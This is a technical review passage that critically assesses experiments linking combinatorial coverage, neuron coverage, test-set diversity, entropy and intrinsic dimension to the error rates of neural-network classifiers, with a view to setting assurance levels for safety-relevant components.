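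Some of this advantage may come from an easier test set, because moving unusual images into the training set also removed them from the test set. If the classifier would have got all 146 wrong, removing them alone would raise the score by about 1.3 points, more than the whole advantage. For the 157 images, the same effect could explain up to 1.4 of the 2 points.

### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a convolutional network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on 10,000 rotated digits at each of six angles. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, how dense the ink is (in four ranges), and its region. The regions were 25 squares on a map of the images after compression by an autoencoder, a network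 that reduces each image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of attribute values was missing from the upright digits.

| Rotation | Gap (pairs missing from training) | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
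| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on the uncovered images, which is good evidence that missing combinations can identify difficult inputs. But the gap hardly changes as accuracy falls: it is 7% at both 15° and 75°, although the network gets 5% of images wrong at 15° and 80% at 75°. Accuracy fell 82 points, from 99% on upright digits to 17% at 90°. If the network had done as well on uncovered images as on covered ones, its accuracy at 90° would still have been only 21%, so the uncovered images account for 4 points of the fall.

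Cody and colleagues do report a correlation between coverage and accuracy, but for the reverse comparison, the share of *training* pairs missing from the rotated images, which rises steadily from 4% at 15° to 28% at 90°. With the satellite images, the loss matched the share of *new* pairs missing from the training data. An engineer has to choose between these two measures before seeing the accuracy, and the two experiments favour different choices.

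The correlation also disappeared when the researchers left out the region attribute, because loops and ink density barely change when a digit is rotated. They knew that rotation was the problem and could add an attribute that responds to it. The developer of a pedestrian detector may not know which change in the world will cause problems, and someone has to label every image for each attribute the developer considers.

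Another test compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15° with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. Both were tested on 30,000 digits at 30°, 45° and 60°. The broader training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 and raised overall accuracy from 73% to 85%. However, the second network had a third more training images and had already trained on one of the test angles, so the higher accuracy may have little to do with coverage.

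Retraining the upright-digit network only on uncovered images did not improve it, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample made the results worse. The opposite happened with the satellite images. Adding images from the same regions as the uncovered digit images did help, perhaps because these were less extreme.

### Six small datasets

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, looked for a more general pattern in six public datasets of 178 to 3,810 rows, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They divided numerical attributes into five ranges and trained three standard kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each dataset. Then they measured the share of training combinations missing from the test rows that the classifier got right, and the share missing from the rows it got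 wrong. The two shares differed in almost every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

The difference in size between the two groups could produce the same result. One of the rice classifiers was 92% accurate, so it got about 701 of the 762 test rows right and 61 wrong. A group of 61 rows will usually contain fewer combinations than a group of 701, even if the errors fall at random. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference in combinations grows with accuracy, which fits this explanation because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of right and wrong rows, which they do not describe doing.

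### Leaving a combination out on purpose

When a classifier moves to a new region, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell whether missing combinations caused a loss of accuracy. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the digit paper, describe a better-controlled experiment on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They left one combination at a time out of the training data, trained a new model from scratch each time, and tested it on images with and without that combination. They kept the training set size, network design and training settings the same.

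The table gives p-values for each attribute. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if leaving the combination out had no effect. Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the model finds.

| Attribute | p-value, precision | p-value, recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
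| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Camera tilt | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

The researchers found no difference in a control analysis (p = 0.42 for precision and 0.90 for recall). At the usual threshold of 0.05, resolution counts as important, and so does season for recall. But testing five attributes gives five chances of a false alarm, so a cautious analyst would divide the threshold by five. Only biome and hour of day pass at 0.01.

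This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a missing combination can itself cause errors, but it also suggests that many gaps are harmless. Missing combinations of camera tilt lower a dataset's coverage as much as missing landscapes do, although tilt may hardly affect the model. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage can be misleading if it includes unimportant attributes or omits important ones. Finding out which attributes are important requires a new training run for every omitted combination, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

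### Combinations that are present but rare

A combination counts as covered once the data contains a single example of it. One photograph of a cyclist in fog at dusk is enough to cover that combination, but a network trained on a million other images may learn almost nothing from it.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, therefore measured how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study, they trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on an open-source dataset and examined the effect of skew, where some combinations are much more common than others. Performance sometimes fell with skew and sometimes rose. Standard methods for ranking the importance of attributes did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

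For a fixed list of combinations, entropy is highest when all are equally common, and skew lowers it. If performance can rise or fall as skew increases, the entropy of the training data does not reliably predict even the direction of the change. A pilot on one dataset can show that this happens, but it cannot show how often.

A simpler remedy is to require a minimum number of examples of each combination. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts a combination with fewer examples as unsupported, even if it appears in the data. This definition is easy to apply because it does not depend on the classifier. But the number of examples a combination needs varies with the classifier and the task, so the engineer would have to justify the threshold with error rates.

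### Harder inputs and failure rates

A coverage measure can pick out the harder inputs and still miss most of the errors. Of the 10,000 digits rotated by 15°, only 161 were uncovered. The network got 19% of these wrong, or about 31 images. It got only 4% of the 9,839 covered images wrong, but that was about 394 errors, more than nine in ten of the total.

To calculate a failure rate, an engineer needs to know how often each combination occurs in use and how often the component fails on it, as in Dong and colleagues' formula. Set-difference coverage measures neither. The network got about 1 in 100 of the upright test digits wrong even though their gap was zero, and the gap would still have been zero if the network had got 1 in 10,000 wrong.

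## Experiments on neuron coverage and test-set diversity

Combinatorial coverage requires someone to label every image for fog, dusk and any other condition that might matter. Other researchers have looked for scores that need no labels. Some measure how much of a network the tests activate, and others how much the test images differ from one another. Both rest on the assumption that a test set with a higher score exposes more faults.

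### Scores from inside the network

A neuron is a unit of a neural network that combines several numbers into one, called its activation. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage* as a counterpart to the statement coverage of ordinary programs:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a layer has five neurons and the threshold is 0.5. A photograph of a cyclist pushes neurons 1 and 2 above 0.5, and a photograph of a lorry pushes neurons 2 and 4 above it. Together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. Another photograph of the same cyclist would probably cover no new neurons.

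Neuron coverage distinguishes between inputs, unlike statement coverage, but it can reach its maximum too easily. The 10,000 MNIST test digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, while the standard test set for a malware detector covered 100%. Once coverage reaches 100%, it provides no information about further tests.

A refinement called *k-multisection neuron coverage* is harder to max out. The engineer records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

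k-multisection coverage = (sections reached) / (k × number of neurons)

If a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and that range is divided into k = 10 equal sections, activations of 3.2 and 3.9 fall into the same section and 4.1 falls into the next. Researchers often set k to 1,000. One test reaches at most one section per neuron, so 100 tests can then cover at most 10% of the sections.

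*Surprise adequacy* measures how far the network's response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. In the distance-based version, the engineer describes each input by its activations in one layer and calculates

surprise = (distance from the test to the nearest training example of the predicted class) / (distance from that example to the nearest training example of another class)

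If a new image is 3 units from the nearest training image of a cyclist, and that training image is 6 units from the nearest image of anything else, the surprise is 0.5. If the new image were 9 units from the cyclist image instead, the surprise would be 1.5. A likelihood-based version uses kernel density estimation, the smoothing method that Dong and colleagues used for the operational profile, and assigns high surprise to activations that were rare in training. *Surprise coverage* divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the test set reaches, so a set scores well if it mixes familiar inputs with strange ones.

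### Why the number of tests has to stay fixed

In early evaluations of these scores, coverage rose when adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err, were added to the test set, but this also doubled the test set's size. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, separated the two effects for a network that classifies CIFAR10 photographs. Its k-multisection coverage was 58.5% with 5,000 ordinary photographs. Adding 5,000 adversarial ones raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones instead raised it to 64.5%.

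Any score that counts what the tests reach at least once has this problem. Suppose the obstacle detector fails on 1 input in 128 within every cell, so its failures are unrelated to the cells. Fifty random tests from the even profile cover 32% of the cells on average and have a 32% chance of exposing a failure. With 200 tests, both figures are 79%. A researcher who compared small test sets with large ones would find that coverage and fault detection match perfectly, although which cells the tests cover has no effect on the chance of exposing a failure.

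Chen and colleagues therefore compared only test sets of equal size. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, including networks that recognise spoken words and networks that steer cars. For each combination they drew 500 test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. They then calculated the rank correlation between each coverage score and the share of inputs that the network got wrong. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

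With ordinary inputs only, 45 of the 61 correlations were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. None reached 0.4, the usual threshold for a moderate correlation. However, the scores had little to predict, because all the sets came from the same collection and went through the same network, and their error rates differed only by chance. The digit network was 98.7% accurate, so it made about 13 errors, give or take 4, on a random set of 1,000 digits.

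The error rate varied much more in test sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs. In these sets, likelihood-based surprise coverage had high correlations on some networks, about 0.91 for the digits and 0.97 for steering images with parts blocked out. On CIFAR100, which has 100 object classes, the correlations were slightly negative.

The good results also depended on the upper limit the researchers chose for the surprise range. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation with the share of adversarial digits fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. Engineers have no rule for choosing this limit, so the score would be hard to defend in a safety case.

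A program can also use coverage to create new tests, by repeatedly altering images and keeping the versions that raise coverage. Yan and colleagues (2020) compared this with gradient-based methods, which calculate the small change to an image that would most increase the network's error. The coverage-driven method was less effective both at uncovering defects and at making the network more robust. But Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining on gradient-made examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had uncovered. The two methods apparently find different defects, so a tester might still want to use both.

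All these experiments varied the tests, whereas *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared different networks on the same original test set, which is closer to what a grading scheme would have to do. Networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. On the digits, none of the other coverage scores correlated significantly with any measure of robustness.

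### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, ignored the network under test and measured the images. They passed each image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large photograph collection, and used its activations as a list of features. If V is a table with one row per image and one column per feature, then

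geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

The matrix V × Vᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of images, and det is its determinant. For two images whose feature lists have length 1 and whose similarity is s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0.19 for two nearly identical photographs of a cyclist (s = 0.9) and 0.99 for a cyclist and a lorry (s = 0.1). An exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, so the researchers removed duplicates first.

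This score is closely related to entropy, because half the logarithm of the determinant is, apart from a constant, the entropy of a multidimensional bell curve with that matrix as its covariance. Unlike the entropy of an operational profile, it can be computed without a list of cells or their probabilities. It does require a feature extractor, and changing the extractor could change how the same test sets rank. Scores are comparable only between sets of the same size, because each new image multiplies the determinant by the square of its distance from the space that the other images span.

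As a check, the researchers made sets of 100 images with increasing numbers of object classes. Geometric diversity rose steadily with the number of classes. They also tried a score based on how well each set compresses, which estimates its information content more directly. They dropped this score because it stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 however many classes the set contained, and took about an hour to calculate for each set.

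Aghababaeyan and colleagues then had to decide what counts as a fault. A network has no faulty line of code to point to, as an ordinary program does, and many wrong answers may share one cause. The researchers collected all the images that a network got wrong, described each by its VGG-16 features and its true and predicted classes, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar images. They counted each cluster as one fault.

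| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Test images wrong | Faults (clusters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 | 87.9% | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 12-layer network | 82.9% | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

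To test whether a cluster has a common cause, the researchers retrained the two CIFAR10 networks on 85% of the images in one cluster at a time. The retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. This is reasonable support for the method, though the 28–30% accuracy on other clusters shows that the clusters do not represent fully separate faults.

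For each network, the researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, which gave 30 settings. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 settings. For a simpler diversity score, based on the standard deviation of the features, the correlation was significant and positive in 10 settings. The same was true in 5 settings for k-multisection coverage, 2 for neuron coverage, 3 for likelihood-based surprise coverage and none for distance-based surprise coverage. Across all seven coverage scores, 18 of 210 correlations were significant and positive, when chance alone would produce about 5.

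The strongest correlations were modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 for the digits, the clothes and the 12-layer CIFAR10 network, so diversity accounts for roughly 6–15% of the variation in the ranking by faults. The results are also more consistent than expected. With 60 test sets, a true correlation of 0.31 would reach significance only about two times in three, so 30 significant results out of 30 would be very unlikely if the settings were independent. A replication with more test sets would be worthwhile.

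VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters, so a test set that is spread out in those features may reach more clusters for that reason alone. To check for this effect, the researchers clustered all the test images for two of the networks, whether correctly classified or not. Test sets that reached more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This is some evidence against the effect, but counting the faults with a different feature extractor would be a more direct check.

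In preliminary experiments that Aghababaeyan and colleagues mention only in passing, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of images that the network got wrong. This is the most important result for setting an assurance level. They consider this share misleading because many errors repeat the same problem. That is a good reason not to use it when a developer wants to find as many different problems as possible, but a safety target limits the failure rate, which depends on how often each fault occurs.

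### Coverage for language models

Most of this work used image networks, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage scores on language models, including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The tasks included sorting news stories, judging whether a review is positive, translating and summarising.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation for every token. Measuring neuron coverage on text therefore requires deciding how to combine these activations, a choice that does not arise with a single photograph. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the whole text, which keeps the calculation manageable but can hide a neuron's strong response to one word, such as "not", in a long passage. They left out scores that count combinations of neurons,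 as combinatorial coverage does for conditions, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

One experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes left the model's answer the same, and others made it wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, adding texts with harmful changes should raise it much more than adding texts with harmless ones. In the decoder-only models (GPT-2 and LLaMA), harmless changes raised k-multisection coverage by 3.8 percentage points and harmful ones by 4.2. Across all models and scores, the two increases differed by an average of about 0.3 points.

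The scores were better at detecting variety. The researchers compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly rewording a small sample of them. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification settings. It was also usually higher when a set contained two classes instead of one. Where it failed, it had often already reached its maximum. With a low threshold, the original texts covered 100% of BERT's neurons, which left no room for a difference.

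Neuron coverage also helped little in generating new tests, increasing the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that current coverage scores can be used to assess simple diversity but do little to reveal errors, and that testers should weigh the benefit against the computation required. The models they studied are far smaller than today's leading ones, which would require much more computation. Outside testers cannot calculate these scores for a model whose developer keeps its internals private.

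### Faults that never reach the output

Code coverage does not guarantee that tests will find faults in ordinary programs either. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs written by five language models. They excluded the 43,272 that almost any test would expose and kept the hardest fault for each task, which left 6,066. From a large pool of tests, they then assembled sets that reached the highest coverage available under each of three criteria: statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing, which checks whether the tests detect small deliberate changes to the program.

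On average, these test sets made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one in only 32–39% of cases and reported a fault in 1–2%. Most of this gap arose because the tests' expected answers, which a language model had also written, often failed to flag the faulty behaviour. Because Hamidi and colleagues deliberately selected hard faults, the percentages do not describe typical programs.

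One reason is that an error can disappear on its way to the output. Clark and Hierons proposed an entropy measure for this, which they called *squeeziness*. It is the entropy that a program loses between its input and its output:

squeeziness = entropy of the inputs − entropy of the outputs

Suppose two programs each receive a whole-number temperature from 0 to 99 degrees, with all values equally likely. The input entropy is 6.64 bits for both. The first program displays the temperature, so its output entropy is also 6.64 bits and it loses no information. The second switches the heating on below 20 degrees. Its output is "on" 20% of the time and "off" otherwise, so its output entropy is 0.72 bits and it loses 5.92 bits.

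Suppose a fault makes both programs read the temperature five degrees too high. The display is wrong for every input, so a single test exposes the fault. The heating control is wrong only between 15 and 19 degrees, which is 5% of inputs, so a tester needs about 59 random tests for a 95% chance of catching it. A measure of what each program does with its input can distinguish these two cases, but input entropy cannot because it is the same for both.

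Squeeziness also has limits. The parity function described earlier turns 20 bits of input into one bit of output, so it loses 19 bits, far more than the heating control. Yet an error in any single input bit always reverses the output, so no such error stays hidden. In a camera network, sensor noise inflates squeeziness just as it inflates input entropy. A classifier with ten classes has an output entropy of at most 3.3 bits, so good and bad classifiers both lose nearly all the input entropy, and the total loss hardly helps to compare them.

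High squeeziness also does not mean that a program fails often. The fault in the heating control is harder to find than the one in the display because it causes fewer failures. The danger is that the operational profile may change. If the developer tests only in summer, when the temperature never drops below 20 degrees, the fault will not appear until winter. A sensible response, which does not require a higher assurance level, is to check the internal temperature reading directly and add tests near 20 degrees.

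### Choosing tests and setting a level

When a developer can label just 300 of 30,000 images, a score for choosing them only has to do better than chance, and geometric diversity may do so. It takes seconds to calculate for a few hundred images, and a poor choice wastes some labelling effort. However, the chosen images will over-represent unusual conditions, as a dataset built for completeness does, so the developer needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

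An assurance level has to distinguish between components, but Chen et al. and Aghababaeyan et al. calculated correlations across test sets for one network at a time. Their results therefore cannot show whether networks with more varied inputs fail more often. If the true correlation between a component's score and its failure rate were 0.3, researchers would need to compare about 85 components for an 80% chance of detecting it.

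A grade based on the diversity of a test set would also be easy to manipulate. The developer usually chooses the test images, and could obtain a less demanding assurance level by submitting less varied ones. To prevent this, the assessor would have to draw the images from records of actual use. Geometric diversity would then describe the operating conditions instead of the developer's choices, but the assessor would still need evidence that it predicts failures.

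## Experiments relating data entropy and intrinsic dimension to model error

To find out whether networks with more varied inputs make more errors, researchers have to compare networks trained on different data. Several groups have done this with public datasets, using entropy or intrinsic dimension as the measure of variety.

### Entropy compared with another complexity measure

Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, define the complexity of a dataset by how large a model has to be to do well on it:

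complexity = ∫ (size of the smallest model that reaches score V) dV

The integral runs from the lowest possible score to the highest because no single score seemed justified as the pass mark. If the model size needed for one dataset rises steadily from zero at the lowest score to 10,000 parameters at a perfect score, and for another it rises steadily from zero to 40,000, the second dataset is four times as complex by this measure.

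Nobody can find the smallest model that reaches each score, so Pereyda and Holder trained many networks with randomly chosen numbers of layers and nodes, fitted a straight line relating size to score, and calculated the area under it. They did this for five datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothes, greyscale versions of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and Cartpole, in which a simulated cart moves left or right to balance a pole. By this measure, CIFAR100 was the most complex and Cartpole the least.

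They then compared these results with the entropy of the images. For each pixel, they took a patch consisting of the pixel and its four neighbours. The patch's entropy ranges from zero, when all five pixels have the same brightness, to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, when all five differ. They averaged the patch entropies over the image and added the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes. After scaling, the entropy figures fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the complexity measure.

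This agreement may have little to do with the images. The image part cannot exceed 2.32 bits, but ten classes add 3.32 bits and a hundred add 6.64, so most of the total comes from the number of possible answers. (The paper gives 3.32 bits for CIFAR100, which is the figure for ten classes. If the calculation contains the same slip, its entropy for CIFAR100 is too low.)

The comparison checks one complexity measure against another, and neither against failures in use. The study's other checks are similar. For example, Pereyda and Holder generated two clusters of points and had networks classify each point by cluster. Complexity rose as the clusters moved closer together and overlapped more. Input entropy would have fallen, because two equally common clusters have up to one bit more entropy when they are far apart than when they coincide.

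An assurance grade would need a measure that engineers can calculate before training, ideally without labels. In *Pre-Deployment Complexity Estimation for Federated Perception Systems*, Solaiman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested such a measure for networks trained across many devices that keep their own data. Their experiments combined the entropy of each image's brightness values with a term for how the classes were divided among the devices. The combined score had a strong negative correlation with accuracy. But they used only three datasets of small grey images, two of handwritten digits and one of clothes, so the experiments contain just three values of entropy. The entropy also does not depend on where the bright and dark pixels are, so scrambling the pixels in an image of a shoe would make the shoe unrecognisable without changing the entropy.

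### Estimating intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

Intrinsic dimension does depend on how the data are arranged. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search distance around one of them doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ. An estimator can therefore work backwards from the distances between images. If T₁ to Tₖ are the distances from one image to its k nearest neighbours, then

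dimension near that image = 1 / (average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) for j = 1 to k − 1)

Suppose the three nearest neighbours are at distances 8, 9 and 10. The logarithms of 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.164, and the inverse of that gives an estimate of 6.1 dimensions. With distances of 2, 5 and 10, the estimate is 0.9, close to the one dimension of a line. To get one figure for a dataset, researchers average the logarithms over all images before taking the inverse.

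Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to common datasets. The ranges below come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours, and the accuracies are the best that anyone had reported at the time:

| Dataset | Classes | Estimated dimension | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 7–13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 9–19 | 99.01% |
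| CIFAR100 (objects) | 100 | 11–23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 10 | 13–26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 26–43 | 88.55% |

All these dimensions are tiny compared with the number of raw values, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet image. Error tends to rise with dimension, with a rank correlation of 0.7, but five datasets in random order would show a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. Error follows the number of classes more closely. The three datasets with ten classes have the lowest errors, followed by the one with 100 and then the one with 1,000. CIFAR100 has a lower estimated dimension than CIFAR10 but ten times the error.

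The estimates also depend on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to images of the digit 1 and got results from 7.9 to 84.7. For pictures of a sculpted face in which only the camera position and lighting varied, the intrinsic dimension is generally thought to be 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. The choice of estimator can also reverse the ranking of two datasets. When Pope and colleagues used an estimator based on only the two nearest neighbours, they got 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR10.

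The estimates also depend on how the developer collects the data. *3L-D* (2026) measured a dataset of video frames taken in different levels of light, and attributes its low estimates to the similarity of successive frames. A continuous recording from a car could therefore produce a lower estimate than separate photographs of the same roads.

### Varying the dimension on purpose

Datasets differ in more than intrinsic dimension, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Pope and colleagues therefore made synthetic photographs with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. Fixing all but 16 of those numbers at zero limited the images' intrinsic dimension to at most 16.

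They generated four datasets of images, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 free numbers. Each dataset had two classes, basenjis and beagles, and each image had 3,072 raw values. They trained the same type of network on growing numbers of images and measured its error on 1,700 others. With more free numbers, the network needed more training images to reach a given error. In a second experiment, they kept 128 free numbers and resized the images to between 16 and 256 pixels a side, which hardly changed the number of training images needed. The generator's own images were 128 pixels a side, and enlarging them to 256 copied pixels without adding detail.

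This is good evidence that intrinsic dimension affects how much training data a network needs. The effect held, with some exceptions, in experiments that used two classes at a time from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10 and ImageNet to remove the difference in the number of classes. It also broadly held in experiments that added noise to CIFAR10 and that scaled, moved, rotated and sheared printed characters.

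A developer could use this result to plan data collection, but the estimator becomes unreliable for richer data. When the generator had 64 free numbers, the estimates ranged from 20 to 32 dimensions, depending on the number of neighbours, and with 128 the range was almost the same. The generator may not make full use of all 128 numbers, but the noise experiment suggests that the estimator also falls short. Adding noise with 2,560 independent directions should have raised the dimension to at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. An engineer might therefore be able to tell a simple dataset from a moderately varied one, but not a varied dataset from an extremely varied one, which is where a stricter grade would matter most.

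How a developer trains a network also affects its error at a given dimension. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) generated images of ten dog classes in the same way, with dimensions of 32, 64 and 128. At each dimension, accuracy was highest at an intermediate setting for how strongly training reshapes the network's internal features.

### Medical images and text

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, tested six networks on seven sets of medical scans and four of ordinary images, always with two classes and 500 to 1,750 training images. Their starting point is that a network which fits its training data will usually treat a new image like a similar one it has already seen. With N training images of dimension d, the distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), which gives the approximate limit

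error ≤ constant × K × N^(−1/d)

where K describes how abruptly the right answer changes between similar images. To halve this limit, the developer needs 2ᵈ times as many images, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10 and a million times as many for d = 20. Real networks may improve faster, because this is an upper limit.

Within each group of datasets, error usually rose with dimension. But networks did much worse on medical scans than on ordinary images of similar dimension, even when the training sets were the same size. Konz and Mazurowski attribute this partly to K, which they call *label sharpness*. They estimate K from the most similar pair of images with different labels, and it was about 2.5 times as high for the medical scans. A small tumour changes a scan's label from healthy to cancer but leaves most of the image the same, whereas ordinary photographs from different classes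 usually look quite different. Konz and Mazurowski concede that other differences between the two groups could also be responsible.

*MS-DKC* (2026) presents a framework for describing datasets of medical images in which a network has to outline a structure, and argues against reducing difficulty to one number. A task with a single type of structure may look simple but be hard because the structure is tiny or has a blurred edge.

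In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of texts was practically uncorrelated with cross-entropy after they adjusted for text length. They estimated intrinsic dimension from a language model's internal representation of each word or word fragment. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Scientific writing had a dimension of about 8, encyclopedic writing about 9, and fiction and opinion about 10.5. If an assessor graded a medical assistant by dimension, questions in the style of a research abstract would count as simple, although a wrong answer to one could be dangerous.

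Sampling also complicates comparisons between collections of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) varied the number of different final words in a dataset. As that number increased, the estimated dimension first fell and then rose. Two assessors who sampled the same collections differently could therefore rank them by dimension in opposite orders.

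### Vulnerability to deliberate changes

Raw dimension hardly affected the number of training images needed, but it may matter when someone alters an image to make the network err. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, the change needed at the largest size was about a sixth of that needed at the smallest for food images, and less than a twentieth for AI-generated images.

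This result depends on measuring the change per pixel value. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total squared change needed rose by a factor of between 1.7 and 7. The change per pixel value still matters because it affects whether a person would notice the alteration. On unaltered images, the networks with larger inputs were usually more accurate. A higher raw dimension thus went with fewer ordinary errors but more vulnerability to faint alterations, so an assessor grading by raw dimension would have to decide which kind of failure the grade should cover.

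Networks trained for the same task can also differ greatly in vulnerability to adversarial attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compared 18 networks that classify CIFAR10 images. For each class, it estimated the dimension of the set of all possible images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a maximum of 3,072, and most of the images in the set looked like noise to a person. This network failed on every test image under attack. For the most robust networks, which withstood attacks on more than 70% of images, the dimension was about 250. Real photographs of a class have a dimension of about 10 by the same measure.

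Salvatore and colleagues argue that these oversized regions cause the vulnerability, because any image is then close to a region for the wrong class. The correlation across the 18 networks fits this explanation, but the researchers derive the causal link only for a simplified geometric model. It matters more for grading that all 18 networks do the same task on the same kind of images, so any measure of the input alone would give them the same grade.

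Measures of a network's internal representation can differ between networks, but they are available only after training and are not always strongly linked to error. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives a bound on error that depends on both the dimension of the representation and how sharply the network's output can change. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), better language models tended to have a lower dimension in their last layer, but the paper calls this dimension a weak proxy for how well a model generalises.

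### Measures that include the right answer

A model makes an error when its output differs from the right answer, but measures of the input don't depend on the right answer. If someone replaced every label in a dataset with a random one, the entropy and intrinsic dimension of the images would stay the same, but no network could do better than chance on new images.

*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the right answer once the input is known. If an image taken in thick fog is equally likely to show a cyclist or an empty road, one bit remains, and no detector can get more than half of such images right on average. Faint sensor noise does not increase conditional entropy as long as the obstacle stays clear.

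But conditional entropy assumes unlimited computing power. In the parity task described earlier, the inputs fully determine the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero even though many learners fail at the task. Similarly, the encrypted text of a film review still determines whether the review is positive, but an ordinary language model can no longer classify it.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, address this by measuring only the information that a given type of model can use:

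usable information = uncertainty without the input − uncertainty with the input

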